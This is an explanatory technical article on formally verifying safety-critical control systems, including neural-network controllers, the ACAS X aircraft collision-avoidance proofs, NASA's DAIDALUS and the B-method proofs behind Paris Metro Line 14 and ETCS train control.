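Once a proof has eliminated the differential equations, the remaining arithmetic can be the obstacle. Solvers decide it by quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement containing "for every" or "there is" with an equivalent one that contains neither. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. Davenport and Heintz proved in 1988 that in the worst case the resulting formula's size is doubly exponential in the number of variables, n. It grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and 4.3 billion for n = 5, so each additional variable roughly squares the size.

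The worst case involves statements that alternate many times between "for every" and "there is", which are rare in safety proofs. However, the algorithms that solvers commonly use can become very slow as variables are added, even for simpler statements. In a predator–prey problem, KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that a certain quantity stays constant for all positive populations, but its solvers could not answer the arithmetic question of whether the orbit crosses a given circle. For the electrical grid, Geretti and colleagues expect people will have to do part of the arithmetic by hand.

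Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state. A hybrid automaton is a set of modes with equations and switching rules, like the thermostat. The problem is undecidable even for automata with only a few clocks and one stopwatch, which is a clock that the software can pause.

This is because such a system can imitate any computer program. It can store a whole number n as a clock reading of 1/2ⁿ, then add 1 by halving the reading or subtract 1 by doubling it. An algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether any given program eventually stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

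Neither theorem relies on an unproved conjecture, so faster computers and better software won't overturn them. Programs can still solve particular systems, and many of the systems engineers care about are far from the worst case. But every reachability program will sometimes have to answer "unknown" or run forever.

### Neural networks as controllers

A neural network makes the computation harder because the set has to pass through the network each time the controller acts. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which a zonotope represents exactly, and then applies a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the neuron's sum is always positive or always negative across the set, this causes no error. Otherwise, the program has to either over-approximate the result, which adds error, or consider the two cases separately, which could produce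 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for 100 such neurons. Any error passes into the plant, then back into the network at the next control step.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 problems with neural-network controllers, including cruise control, pendulums and networks that help pilots avoid another aircraft. No network has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The problems are the same as in 2025, and the list of solved and unsolved cases is essentially unchanged.

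In one problem, a neural network controls a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and fewer than 10,000 parameters. Over 5 seconds, it acts 50 times and must bring the quadrotor to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. Another program, CROWN-Reach, took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers reduced the range of each of the six uncertain starting values from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which shrank the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume.

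Fewer variables don't necessarily make a problem easier. A spacecraft docking problem has only four variables and linear physics, but no program has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, which makes the spacecraft's speed limit depend on its distance from the target. The controller seems to work in simulations, but the reachable set CORA computes grows uncontrollably.

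How a network is trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. The competition provides two networks with the same architecture for a robot that must drive around an obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states to make it less sensitive to small changes. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

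Three of the programs also found a starting state from which an airplane's controller violates its specification, each in under 7 seconds.

A small change in the model can reverse the result. Three programs verified a pendulum whose neural network controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and the same network fails under that assumption.

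### Proving the parts separately

If the whole system is too large to verify, engineers can try to verify its parts. The simplest approach is to treat each part's inputs from its neighbours as arbitrary disturbances within some range, but this ignores how the parts influence each other. Althoff's method for the electrical grid divides the grid into two subsystems only to estimate the linearisation error, because a completely separate analysis would have lost too much information about the connection between them.

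Contracts keep some of that information by giving each part an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose two neighbouring rooms each have a thermostat that guarantees 18 to 22 degrees, provided that the other room is between 15 and 25. If both rooms start between 18 and 22 degrees, the argument isn't circular, because each guarantee ensures that the other room's assumption holds for the next time step, and so on indefinitely.

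Analyzing the parts of a system separately can take far less computation than analyzing the whole. For a system of ten parts with three variables each, a single Hamilton–Jacobi grid would need 10⁶⁰ points. Separate grids for the parts need 10 million in total, if simple ranges are enough to describe what each part receives from the others.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general mathematical account of assume-guarantee arguments. A part qualifies for such an argument if its next state is safe whenever its current state is safe and its input satisfies the assumption, and if every safe state produces an output that satisfies the guarantee.

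The connections between the parts need a certificate too. The parts' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, must imply every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system. If one of the thermostats could only guarantee 14 to 26 degrees, the connection would fail this test, although each room's own proof would still be valid.

Capucci and Myers also treat stability, meaning that a system settles down after a disturbance. Stability requires what they call "enough slack", because connecting the parts uses up some of each part's ability to settle. For example, if each of two parts keeps its deviation below 1 plus half the other's deviation, neither deviation can exceed 2. If the factor is 1.1 instead of a half, the two inequalities no longer give any limit, since each part may amplify the other's deviation. The work, funded by Britain's Advanced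 Research and Invention Agency, is purely theoretical so far, and Capucci and Myers leave practical software for the future.

*Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, separate certificates for several targets determine a single certificate for the combined target. This would help verify a system that has to both stay safe and stabilize.

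Other methods require a special kind of plant. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) covers systems in which raising a starting value never lowers any later value. These systems are easy to bound because the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a box of starting values enclose all the others. Unheated rooms that exchange heat through a wall have this property. They lose it when thermostats are added, because a room that starts slightly warmer may switch its heater off earlier and end up cooler.

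## What has been proved about aircraft collision avoidance?

The Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, ACAS X, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to succeed TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft have long carried. ACAS X looks up its advice in a numerical table. Platzer and Quesel included the train's controller in their proof, but this table is far too large for that. Researchers instead proved which advice is safe, then compared the table's advice with what they had proved.

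### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X is a last resort for when pilots and air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the pilot's own aircraft. This danger zone is shaped like a hockey puck. For a single intruder, ACAS X has 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also issue no advisory, which engineers call "clear of conflict".

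The developers computed the table in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A near collision carries a large penalty and an advisory carries a small one, because pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. An optimisation program then scored every action in every state by the total penalty expected from that point on. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores of the nearest states in the table and generally picks the action with the best score.

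This makes ACAS X a good compromise on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular advisory is safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, count 648,591,384,375 states in the version they studied. Each state combines a distance, a closing speed, an angle, a relative altitude, two vertical speeds and the status of the previous advisory. Inspecting one state per second would take about 20,000 years. Ordinary software tests, which try every path through a program, don't help much either, because most of the decisions come from the data.

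### Which advice is safe?

The fullest account of the proof is by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They assume that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, which lets them treat every encounter as a head-on one in a vertical plane. The plant then needs only three equations:

r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a

Here r is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft, c is their closing speed, and h is the intruder's height relative to the pilot's aircraft. The pilot's aircraft climbs at rate v relative to the intruder and has vertical acceleration a.

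The controller chooses an advisory, such as a minimum climb rate. The pilot may then choose any acceleration, as long as the aircraft has reached that climb rate or is accelerating towards it at g/4 or more, where g is gravitational acceleration. The designers of ACAS X assume that pilots begin to comply within 5 seconds. If the advisory strengthens an earlier one, they assume a response within 3 seconds and an acceleration of g/3.

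Now consider the slowest climb that still complies. The aircraft accelerates at exactly g/4 until it reaches the required rate, which it then holds. Every other compliant path lies on or above this one, so an intruder that passes safely below the slowest climb also passes safely below all the others. If the slowest climb takes the aircraft a distance x(t) forwards and y(t) upwards in t seconds, the intruder is in the safe region when, for every t ≥ 0,

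|r − x(t)| > 500 or h − y(t) < −100.

This is the implicit form of the safe region. It is easy to understand and convenient for a proof, but a computer can't try every value of t. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also wrote an explicit form by tracing the edge of the puck as it moves along the path. This produced several cases, each with an inequality that doesn't mention time. One of them covers intruders that the aircraft meets after it has reached its target climb rate, w:

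h < w(r − 500)/c − (w − v)²/(2a) − 100.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With a = g/4, the inequality becomes 0 < 25(r − 500)/800 − 38.9 − 100, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 4,900 feet away. That is for a pilot who responds at once, and delays make a large difference:

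| Pilot's response | Time to climb 100 feet | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.6 seconds | 4,900 feet |
| Level for 3 seconds, then complies | 8.6 seconds | 7,300 feet |
| Accelerates downwards at g/3 for 3 seconds, then complies | 17.1 seconds | 14,100 feet |

The delayed version of the proof has to cover the last row, because the model allows the pilot to do anything within a fixed acceleration limit before complying.

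Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X and its predecessor that if the encounter starts in the safe region of some advisory, and every later advisory satisfies its own safe-region condition, no near collision ever occurs. They also proved that the implicit and explicit forms are equivalent. Their first attempt used the explicit form throughout and was much harder. ACAS X is allowed to issue no advisory if some advisory will still be safe a second later, even after the pilot's delay.

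The theorem doesn't depend on the table, so it applies to any system that gives vertical advice of this kind, including later versions of ACAS X. However, it doesn't show that ACAS X itself is safe.

### Comparing the theorem with the table

The explicit form is simple arithmetic, so a program can test it at every state in the table. Jeannin and colleagues (2015) counted the states in which the table's advice fails the test but another advisory would pass. Assuming a 3-second response delay, they found 15,160,434,734 such states, or 2.3 per cent of the total. With an immediate response, the figure was 2.4 per cent.

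The table may still be unsafe in some of the other 97.7 per cent of states, because these include states in which no advisory passes the test, for example because the aircraft are already too close together. Some conflicts are also not dangerous, because the test assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later.

Some of the conflicts did reveal faults. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and the aircraft are closing at 180 feet per second. The own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If nobody intervenes, the own aircraft passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off, and 22 seconds later the aircraft pass 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was an inaccurate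 estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. They also found a similar case independently through simulation and addressed it in a later revision.

The developers objected that most of the conflicts were false alarms, since ACAS X would correct its advice in time. In response, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or later advisories can still make it safe. To prove an advisory safeable, they had to bound the aircraft's path from above as well as below, because a later advisory may reverse the first one. The new test took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. It found fewer than a billion conflicts under every set of assumptions they tried.

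These are more serious because no later advisory may be able to prevent a near collision. In one example, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. The pilot starts to comply after 5 seconds and can respond to a second advisory after 7. By then, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent prevents a near collision, but an initial instruction to climb would have. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into test encounters and gave them to the developers.

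Even this comparison covers only the states stored in the table. ACAS X interpolates between those states, and an action that isn't the best at any of the surrounding states can be the best at a point between them. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for instance when the ground is near. The comparison is therefore an extremely thorough test of the table against a safety criterion that has been proved correct.

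The FAA combined this work with other kinds of evidence. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* comes from a group that became the independent verification and validation team for ACAS X in 2013. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the validation team searched for failures in simulation. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find the most likely sequences of events that lead to a near collision. The simulator could run prototypes of ACAS X itself, including in encounters between three aircraft, which the proofs don't cover.

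### An intruder that makes its own choices

The early proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line, but its pilot may also try to avoid the collision and accidentally make it more likely. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore models the encounter as a hybrid game, a hybrid system with two players who make separate decisions. It uses differential game logic, an extension of dL, to prove that the own aircraft's pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within the model's limits.

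In one model, the intruder can accelerate up or down at any rate up to a fixed limit and can change its acceleration at any time. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to act without knowing how the intruder will accelerate. The pilot's winning strategy is to add the intruder's maximum acceleration to the minimum that the advisory requires. If the advisory requires g/4 and the intruder can accelerate at up to g/4, the pilot accelerates at g/2. The aircraft then separate at least as fast as they would if the intruder flew straight and the pilot complied at g/4, so the safe region for that case still applies.

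This theorem is stronger, but it requires more of the pilot. It shows that a successful manoeuvre exists, and a pilot who accelerates at only the g/4 that ACAS X assumes may not perform it. The pilot's aircraft must also be capable of the extra acceleration. No strategy could guarantee escape from a more agile intruder that is trying to collide.

Another model lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum. The safe region does change here, because the advisory must work for every closing speed in that range. Cleaveland and colleagues don't allow the intruder to turn round and chase the other aircraft. They proved the "safeable" version for an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, but left horizontal manoeuvres for future work.

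Researchers still use these models to develop proof methods. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) re-prove the step from the implicit safe region to the explicit one. The two forms are equivalent only under the model's starting conditions, such as a positive minimum acceleration, so the prover couldn't simply replace one with the other. Prebet and Platzer prove that the replacement is valid at the place where it occurs, and software extends the proof to the whole model. Their version takes 16 tactics, while the original proof of this step used more than 200.

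### Neural networks in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the variant for uncrewed aircraft, and its best-known prototype advises turns. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's onboard computer. Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to approximate the scores, which reduced storage to about 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

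A compressed network may give bad advice where the original table gave good advice. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks. One property was that the network never selects "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. It also found an input for which one network violated a different property, which concerned consistency with the previous advisory.

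A property of this kind concerns a single decision, while a collision results from a sequence of decisions and the aircraft's motion between them. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that such solvers don't support continuous motion and can only handle regions with linear boundaries, although the safe regions for ACAS X are curved. The slides *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* suggest connecting single decisions to collisions by classifying a state as critical if the aircraft can still avoid the intruder, but only by taking a suitable action now.

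Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion in 2022. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the early prototype's networks steered the aircraft into a collision. The networks had satisfied most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked, but those properties were not enough to rule out collisions.

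### DAIDALUS and the meaning of "well clear"

Aviation rules require pilots to look out for other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them. A remote pilot can't look out of the window, so software for uncrewed aircraft needs a numerical definition. NASA's DAIDALUS, short for Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems, uses one that involves both distance and time. With its standard settings for larger uncrewed aircraft, two aircraft are no longer well clear if they are within 450 feet vertically and either of these conditions holds:

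- They are within 4,000 feet horizontally.
- On their present courses they will pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and a measure of the time left is 35 seconds or less.

For aircraft converging head-on at speed c, the measure is (r² − 4,000²)/(rc), where r is the horizontal distance in feet. At 500 feet per second, the measure is 38.4 seconds when the aircraft are 20,000 feet apart and 34.2 seconds when they are 18,000 feet apart. They stop being well clear at about 18,400 feet, or three nautical miles. ACAS X's danger zone is much smaller, because DAIDALUS is meant to act earlier, while the remote pilot still has time for an ordinary manoeuvre.

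DAIDALUS predicts whether the aircraft will lose this separation, alerts the pilot and displays which headings, speeds and altitudes would lead to a conflict. César Muñoz and colleagues at NASA specified its core algorithms and proved them correct in PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover. Researchers had already used PVS to verify the geometry of two earlier avoidance algorithms, KB3D and KB2D, as Cleaveland and colleagues note. The NASA team also proved facts about the definition of well clear, including that it is symmetric, so two aircraft with the same data always agree on whether they are well clear.

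The released DAIDALUS software is written in Java and C++ and, unlike the verified algorithms, rounds its numbers. NASA's engineers checked it by comparing its results with those of the PVS versions on the same encounters. This can reveal programming mistakes and serious rounding errors, but only in the encounters they tried. DAIDALUS's theorems are therefore linked to its code by testing, as is also the case for ACAS X's table.

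RTCA, which writes technical standards for US aviation, included DAIDALUS as a reference implementation in DO-365, its 2017 standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Manufacturers can compare their products with DAIDALUS's verified algorithms, but they don't have to use them or produce proofs of their own.

### What the proofs assume about pilots, sensors and intruders

The ACAS X theorems apply only if pilots follow the system's advice. Pilots sometimes receive conflicting instructions, as they did from TCAS and air traffic control before the collision over Überlingen in 2002. Even for pilots who comply, the results depend heavily on how much they might accelerate first. In the "safeable" comparison with the longest delay, Jeannin and colleagues found 32 million conflicts if pilots barely accelerate before complying, and 899 million if they may accelerate at up to g/2. They acknowledge that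 the g/2 assumption may be unrealistic. A smaller limit would remove many false alarms, but the theorem would then not apply to a pilot who exceeded it.

Like the train's proof, the ACAS X proofs assume exact measurements. In the earlier example of two level aircraft, the intruder might actually be 50 feet higher than the sensors indicate. Climbing at 25 feet per second, the own aircraft would then need two more seconds to clear it, during which the two aircraft would close by another 1,600 feet. ACAS X allows for uncertain measurements when it chooses an advisory, but the comparison with the safe regions does not.

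DAIDALUS projects an intruder's current velocity forwards and updates its prediction as new data arrive, so a sudden turn can invalidate what it has just displayed. The hybrid games allow for some manoeuvres, but require a limit on the intruder's acceleration. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer this limit from the type of aircraft, which is easier for an airliner that broadcasts its identity than for an unidentified drone.

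## What has been proved about train control?

Paris Metro Line 14 has run without drivers since October 1998. Software determines how far each train may go, when it must brake and when its doors may open. Engineers used the B method to prove the safety-critical software as they wrote it, whereas the ACAS X researchers compared an existing table with a rule they had proved separately.

According to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), RATP, the company that runs the Paris metro, turned to proof after an earlier train control system, SACEM, passed its validation tests and then behaved unsafely in trials on the track. Software experts constructed proofs without special tools and found safety faults that the tests had missed. RATP then paid for the development of a tool, Atelier B, and required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for Line 14.

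### Refining a rule into code

Engineers using the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed, start with an abstract model of what a program must achieve. They rewrite it in steps called refinements, each closer to code, until a translator can convert the last version into a programming language such as Ada. At every step, the tool Atelier B generates proof obligations, mathematical statements which, if true, guarantee that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.

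A simplified version of one of Line 14's rules shows how this works. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, explain that the anticollision software sends each automatic train a target, a point that the train must not pass. The software divides the track into "virtual blocks" and works out which of them may contain a train. Suppose the blocks are numbered from 1 to N in the direction of travel, and our train is in block p. The abstract model contains a set, *occupied*, of the blocks ahead that may contain another train. Its rule is:

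choose any t from p to N such that none of the blocks p + 1, …, t is in *occupied*.

If the train is in block 12 and another train is in block 17, t may be any block from 12 to 16. The rule is nondeterministic, like the choice of acceleration in Platzer and Quesel's model, so the programmer can decide how to find t.

The first refinement replaces the set with a list of true-or-false values called occ, which a computer can store. A linking condition requires occ[i] to be true exactly when block i is in *occupied*, and the proof obligations require every operation to preserve this condition. For example, when a train enters block 17, the abstract model adds 17 to the set, so the refined version must make occ[17] true.

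The second refinement supplies an algorithm:

t := p; while t < N and occ[t + 1] is false, t := t + 1.

This produces four main obligations:

- Blocks p + 1 to t are free when the loop starts. This is true because t = p, so there are no such blocks.
- If those blocks are free before a pass through the loop, they are free afterwards. This is true because the program checks block t + 1 before moving on to it.
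- The program never looks up a block beyond N. This is true because it continues only while t < N.
- The loop ends. This is true because N − t falls by one in each pass and can't go below zero.

The first two obligations make "blocks p + 1 to t are free" an invariant, so the final t satisfies the abstract rule. If a programmer wrote occ[t] instead of occ[t + 1], the second obligation would be false and therefore unprovable. In our example, the faulty loop would end with t = 17, the block where the other train is.

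### The figures for Line 14

Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, compares Line 14 with the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, which Siemens developed with B several years later:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
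| Effort for those proofs, in person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The last row is an estimate that assumes one person completes 15 interactive proofs a day. It leaves out writing the models, so it covers only a small part of the work the method required. Abrial attributes the improvement at Roissy to a tool that partly automates refinement. In both projects, the engineers used B only for the safety-critical third of the software. They ran no unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code) on that third and relied on tests of the whole program.

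Accounts of the faults differ. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that nobody detected a bug in Line 14's proved software after the proof was complete, in validation, track tests or service. They work for ClearSy, which distributes Atelier B, but Bonvoisin, who worked for the customer, also wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification since the line opened.

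Boulanger and Gallardo report that, before the opening, an RATP team checked the software independently of Matra, running more than 5,000 tests in a simulated environment. The team raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, over three versions of three applications. Matra corrected the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

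The two accounts are compatible if the anomalies came from versions whose proofs were still incomplete, or from code that correctly implemented a faulty specification, but neither source gives their cause. The 400 criticisms are easier to explain, because refinement preserves whatever the abstract model requires, including its mistakes. If that model left out trains with human drivers, which Line 14's system also had to handle, the code would leave them out too, even if every proof obligation were true.

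The original system ran for about 25 years. Its replacement carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) describes the original software as still protecting the line, but Siemens is the better authority because it absorbed Matra's business and carried out the replacement.

### Later lines

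Abrial lists projects using B for metros in New York, Barcelona and Prague, and for Line 1 in Paris. The largest user may be Alstom, whose Urbalis 400 system controls trains on more than 100 metros with 1,250 kilometres of line, according to Lecomte and colleagues. They also report that a typical on-board program that stops a train from speeding has 23,000 proof obligations. Atelier B proves 83 per cent of these automatically, leaving about 3,900 for people to prove.

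To help the prover, engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to that project. The tool could prove 85 per cent of them, and people had to prove the other 450 or so by hand. This is a weak point because a false rule could let the tool "prove" a false obligation. KeYmaera X avoids the problem by requiring every proof step to pass through its kernel.

B also suits smaller programs, such as the controllers for the glass doors along a platform's edge, which must open only when a train has stopped in the right place. Some of these programs fit into 64 kilobytes of memory. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), the proved model of such a controller guarantees correct behaviour if no component fails.

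Some suppliers were unwilling to use B, and European competition rules prevented RATP from requiring it in calls for bids. RATP therefore developed PERF, a method for proving properties of suppliers' existing software. A program translates the supplier's code into a formal model, and a prover searches for ways it could violate the safety requirements. Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that had survived the normal validation phase. PERF also reduced the total validation workload by about 25 per cent.

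Those are RATP's own figures for its method, but they are better evidence that proof works than Line 14's clean record, which may simply be due to good programmers. With PERF, testers and provers examined the same software, and the provers found dangerous faults that the testers had missed.

### Physics as a safety margin

Abrial describes B as a method for discrete systems, which change in separate steps. The rule for choosing a target fits this description because it concerns blocks and contains no speeds or times. Braking involves physics, but the B models represent it as arithmetic. Lecomte and colleagues explain that the software calculates each train's braking curve in whole numbers, using the slopes and other features of the track.

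Suppose a program calculates stopping distances in whole centimetres for a train moving at 40 km/h, or 1,111 cm/s, and the engineers assume that its brakes provide at least 100 cm/s². The formula v²/(2b) gives 6,171.6 cm, so the program has to round up to 6,172. With B, engineers can prove that the program always rounds in the safe direction, but not that the brakes will provide 100 cm/s². If the brakes provide only 90, the train needs almost seven metres more. Engineers allow for this by choosing a cautious braking rate or adding a fixed distance, but both enter the proof only as numbers. In dL, by contrast, the train's motion is part of the theorem.

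The proof also depends on the data that describe the track. Line 14's developers kept these data separate from the code so that the same program could run in different places. If the data put a platform 30 metres from its real position, a correct program will stop trains in the wrong place. Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP's team reconstructed the track data from the data in the software, compared the result with the original, and found "a great many errors".

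Engineers have since automated much of this checking. For a typical line, people used to spend more than six months checking 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules. Lecomte and colleagues report that a program now does it in minutes, once someone has written the rules formally.

Faulty hardware can also make a proved program run incorrectly. Line 14's computers therefore attached check codes to their data, so that a hardware error would produce an invalid code.

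To connect all these assumptions, engineers have extended proof from the software to the entire railway. They use Event-B, a relative of B that can describe equipment and operating procedures as well as programs. For New York's line 7, they wrote a collection of models, each only one or two pages long, which together explain why the system is safe and what each part must contribute. Engineers have since used the method on all of Paris's new automatic lines. It makes the safety argument explicit, but braking performance still has to be measured. Bonvoisin judged in 2016 that safety-critical software was almost mastered, and that this was "by far, not the case for the system level".

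### Movement authorities by radio

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common standard for main-line railways. In its more advanced levels, a trackside computer called a radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which sets how far the train may go. The train's own computer calculates when the train has to brake.

Platzer and Quesel's hybrid-systems study, which supplied the stopping-distance proof for a single train, also covers the messages from the radio block centre. In their model, a movement authority consists of a point m and a speed d, and the train must not be going faster than d once it passes m. A train at position z with speed v can obey if

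v² − d² ≤ 2b(m − z).

Now suppose that the centre replaces the authority (m₁, d₁) with a new one, (m₂, d₂). The centre may not know exactly where the train is or how fast it's moving. It can still be sure that any train able to obey the old authority can obey the new one, provided that

d₁² − d₂² ≤ 2b(m₂ − m₁).

That is because adding this inequality to the one for the old authority cancels d₁² and m₁ and leaves v² − d₂² ≤ 2b(m₂ − z), the inequality for the new authority.

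For example, suppose a train with b = 0.5 m/s² has permission to pass the 10-kilometre point at 30 m/s, and the centre then tells it to stop. With d₁ = 30 and d₂ = 0, the condition requires m₂ to be at least 900 metres beyond the 10-kilometre point, because the train might arrive there at 30 m/s and need 900 metres to stop. If the centre chose a nearer point, the train might be unable to obey, however good its controller was. The proof therefore places requirements on both the train's computer and the centre's, which different companies may have built. The centre must also never authorise two trains to use the same piece of track.

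Platzer and Quesel's train brakes at a constant rate, apart from a limited disturbance. The US Federal Railroad Administration has a more realistic model of train motion, and Aditi Kabra, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer verified controllers for it in 2022. It adds several forces, which can change the stopping distance considerably. Take the train from the earlier proof, which needs 2,500 metres to stop from 50 m/s on level track:

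- On a downhill slope of one per cent, gravity reduces the braking rate from 0.5 to about 0.4 m/s², and the train needs 3,110 metres.
- Air brakes don't act at once, since the change in air pressure has to travel along the train. If the braking force takes ten seconds to build up steadily, the train needs about 250 metres more than on level track with immediate braking.
- Air resistance helps the train stop, but it weakens as the train slows down.

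Air resistance also complicates the mathematics because it depends on the train's speed, which in turn depends on the resistance. The train's position therefore no longer follows a polynomial formula. A safety proof that leaves out air resistance is still valid, because the real train would stop sooner than the model predicts, but the controller would brake earlier than necessary and the line could carry fewer trains. Assuming the steepest slope everywhere is also safe and has the same drawback. Including these forces in the proof lets the controller brake later without giving up the guarantee.

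Researchers have also used hybrid models to study movement authorities in China's equivalent of ETCS. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, describes the study, which modelled both the software's decisions and the train's continuous motion and verified them with a prover built on Isabelle/HOL.

### Hybrid Level 3

Most railways detect trains with track equipment that registers whether a section is occupied. ETCS Level 3 doesn't need this equipment, because each train reports its own position and confirms that it is still complete. The next train may follow up to a safe distance behind the rear of the train ahead, so trains can run closer together. But if a freight train loses its last wagons and still reports that it is complete, the radio block centre may send another train into them. ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025), in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical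 Systems*, say that concerns about locating trains safely without track equipment have so far kept Level 3 out of service.

Hybrid Level 3 is a compromise that keeps some track equipment and divides each detected section into virtual subsections, much like the virtual blocks on Line 14. Suppose a three-kilometre section has six subsections, and a train in the last one is reporting normally. A second train can use the first five, whereas the track equipment alone would show the entire section as occupied. If the first train stops reporting, the system eventually has to treat the other subsections as possibly occupied until the equipment shows that the whole section is clear.

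The difficulty lies in the word "eventually", because messages may arrive late, the track equipment takes time to react, and a train may lose its radio connection just as it splits in two. The rules have to cover every order in which these events can happen, which is a discrete problem that suits B and similar methods. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues report that one team built a B model of Hybrid Level 3 and identified more than 30 issues. The team then ran the model itself, rather than code written from it, in a real-life demonstration. Several other groups have analysed Hybrid Level 3 with different tools.

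Satellite navigation might one day replace the track equipment, but its position errors are statistical, so a proof can't simply assume that they never exceed a limit such as ten metres. Researchers working on a satellite-based positioning system for Florence's tramways therefore used statistical model checking, which runs many simulations to estimate how likely the system is to meet a requirement.

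### Why rail suits proof

A train moves along a line, so its model needs only one position and one speed. Two aircraft in the ACAS X proofs can pass above, below or beside each other, and their pilots can increase the risk of collision by choosing the wrong direction. Trains can't swerve, so for two on the same track, the main question is whether the one behind can stop in time.

Trains also have a safe state, which is to stand still. If the radio fails, a sensor gives an impossible reading or a check code is invalid, the software can apply the brakes. It doesn't have to work out what went wrong. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so ACAS X has to give good advice even when its information is poor. (Stopping is not always safe for passengers, for example in a tunnel full of smoke, but it does prevent collisions.)

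The railway also controls much of the environment. On an automated metro, tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and cars off the track. The operator chooses the trains, can measure every slope and can test the brakes before the line opens. The railway can therefore often make the proof's assumptions true, whereas the designers of ACAS X cannot control other aircraft. Railways have less control over main lines, which have level crossings, older trains and several operators.

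Much of the safety logic in train control was discrete before anyone tried to verify it. At stations and junctions, an interlocking system prevents two trains from receiving conflicting routes. Its rules come from tables listing which points must be locked and which sections must be free before a signal may turn green. Engineers can translate such a table directly into true-or-false statements and have a program check every combination. A large station can have so many combinations that the program runs out of memory, so researchers split the station into smaller areas.

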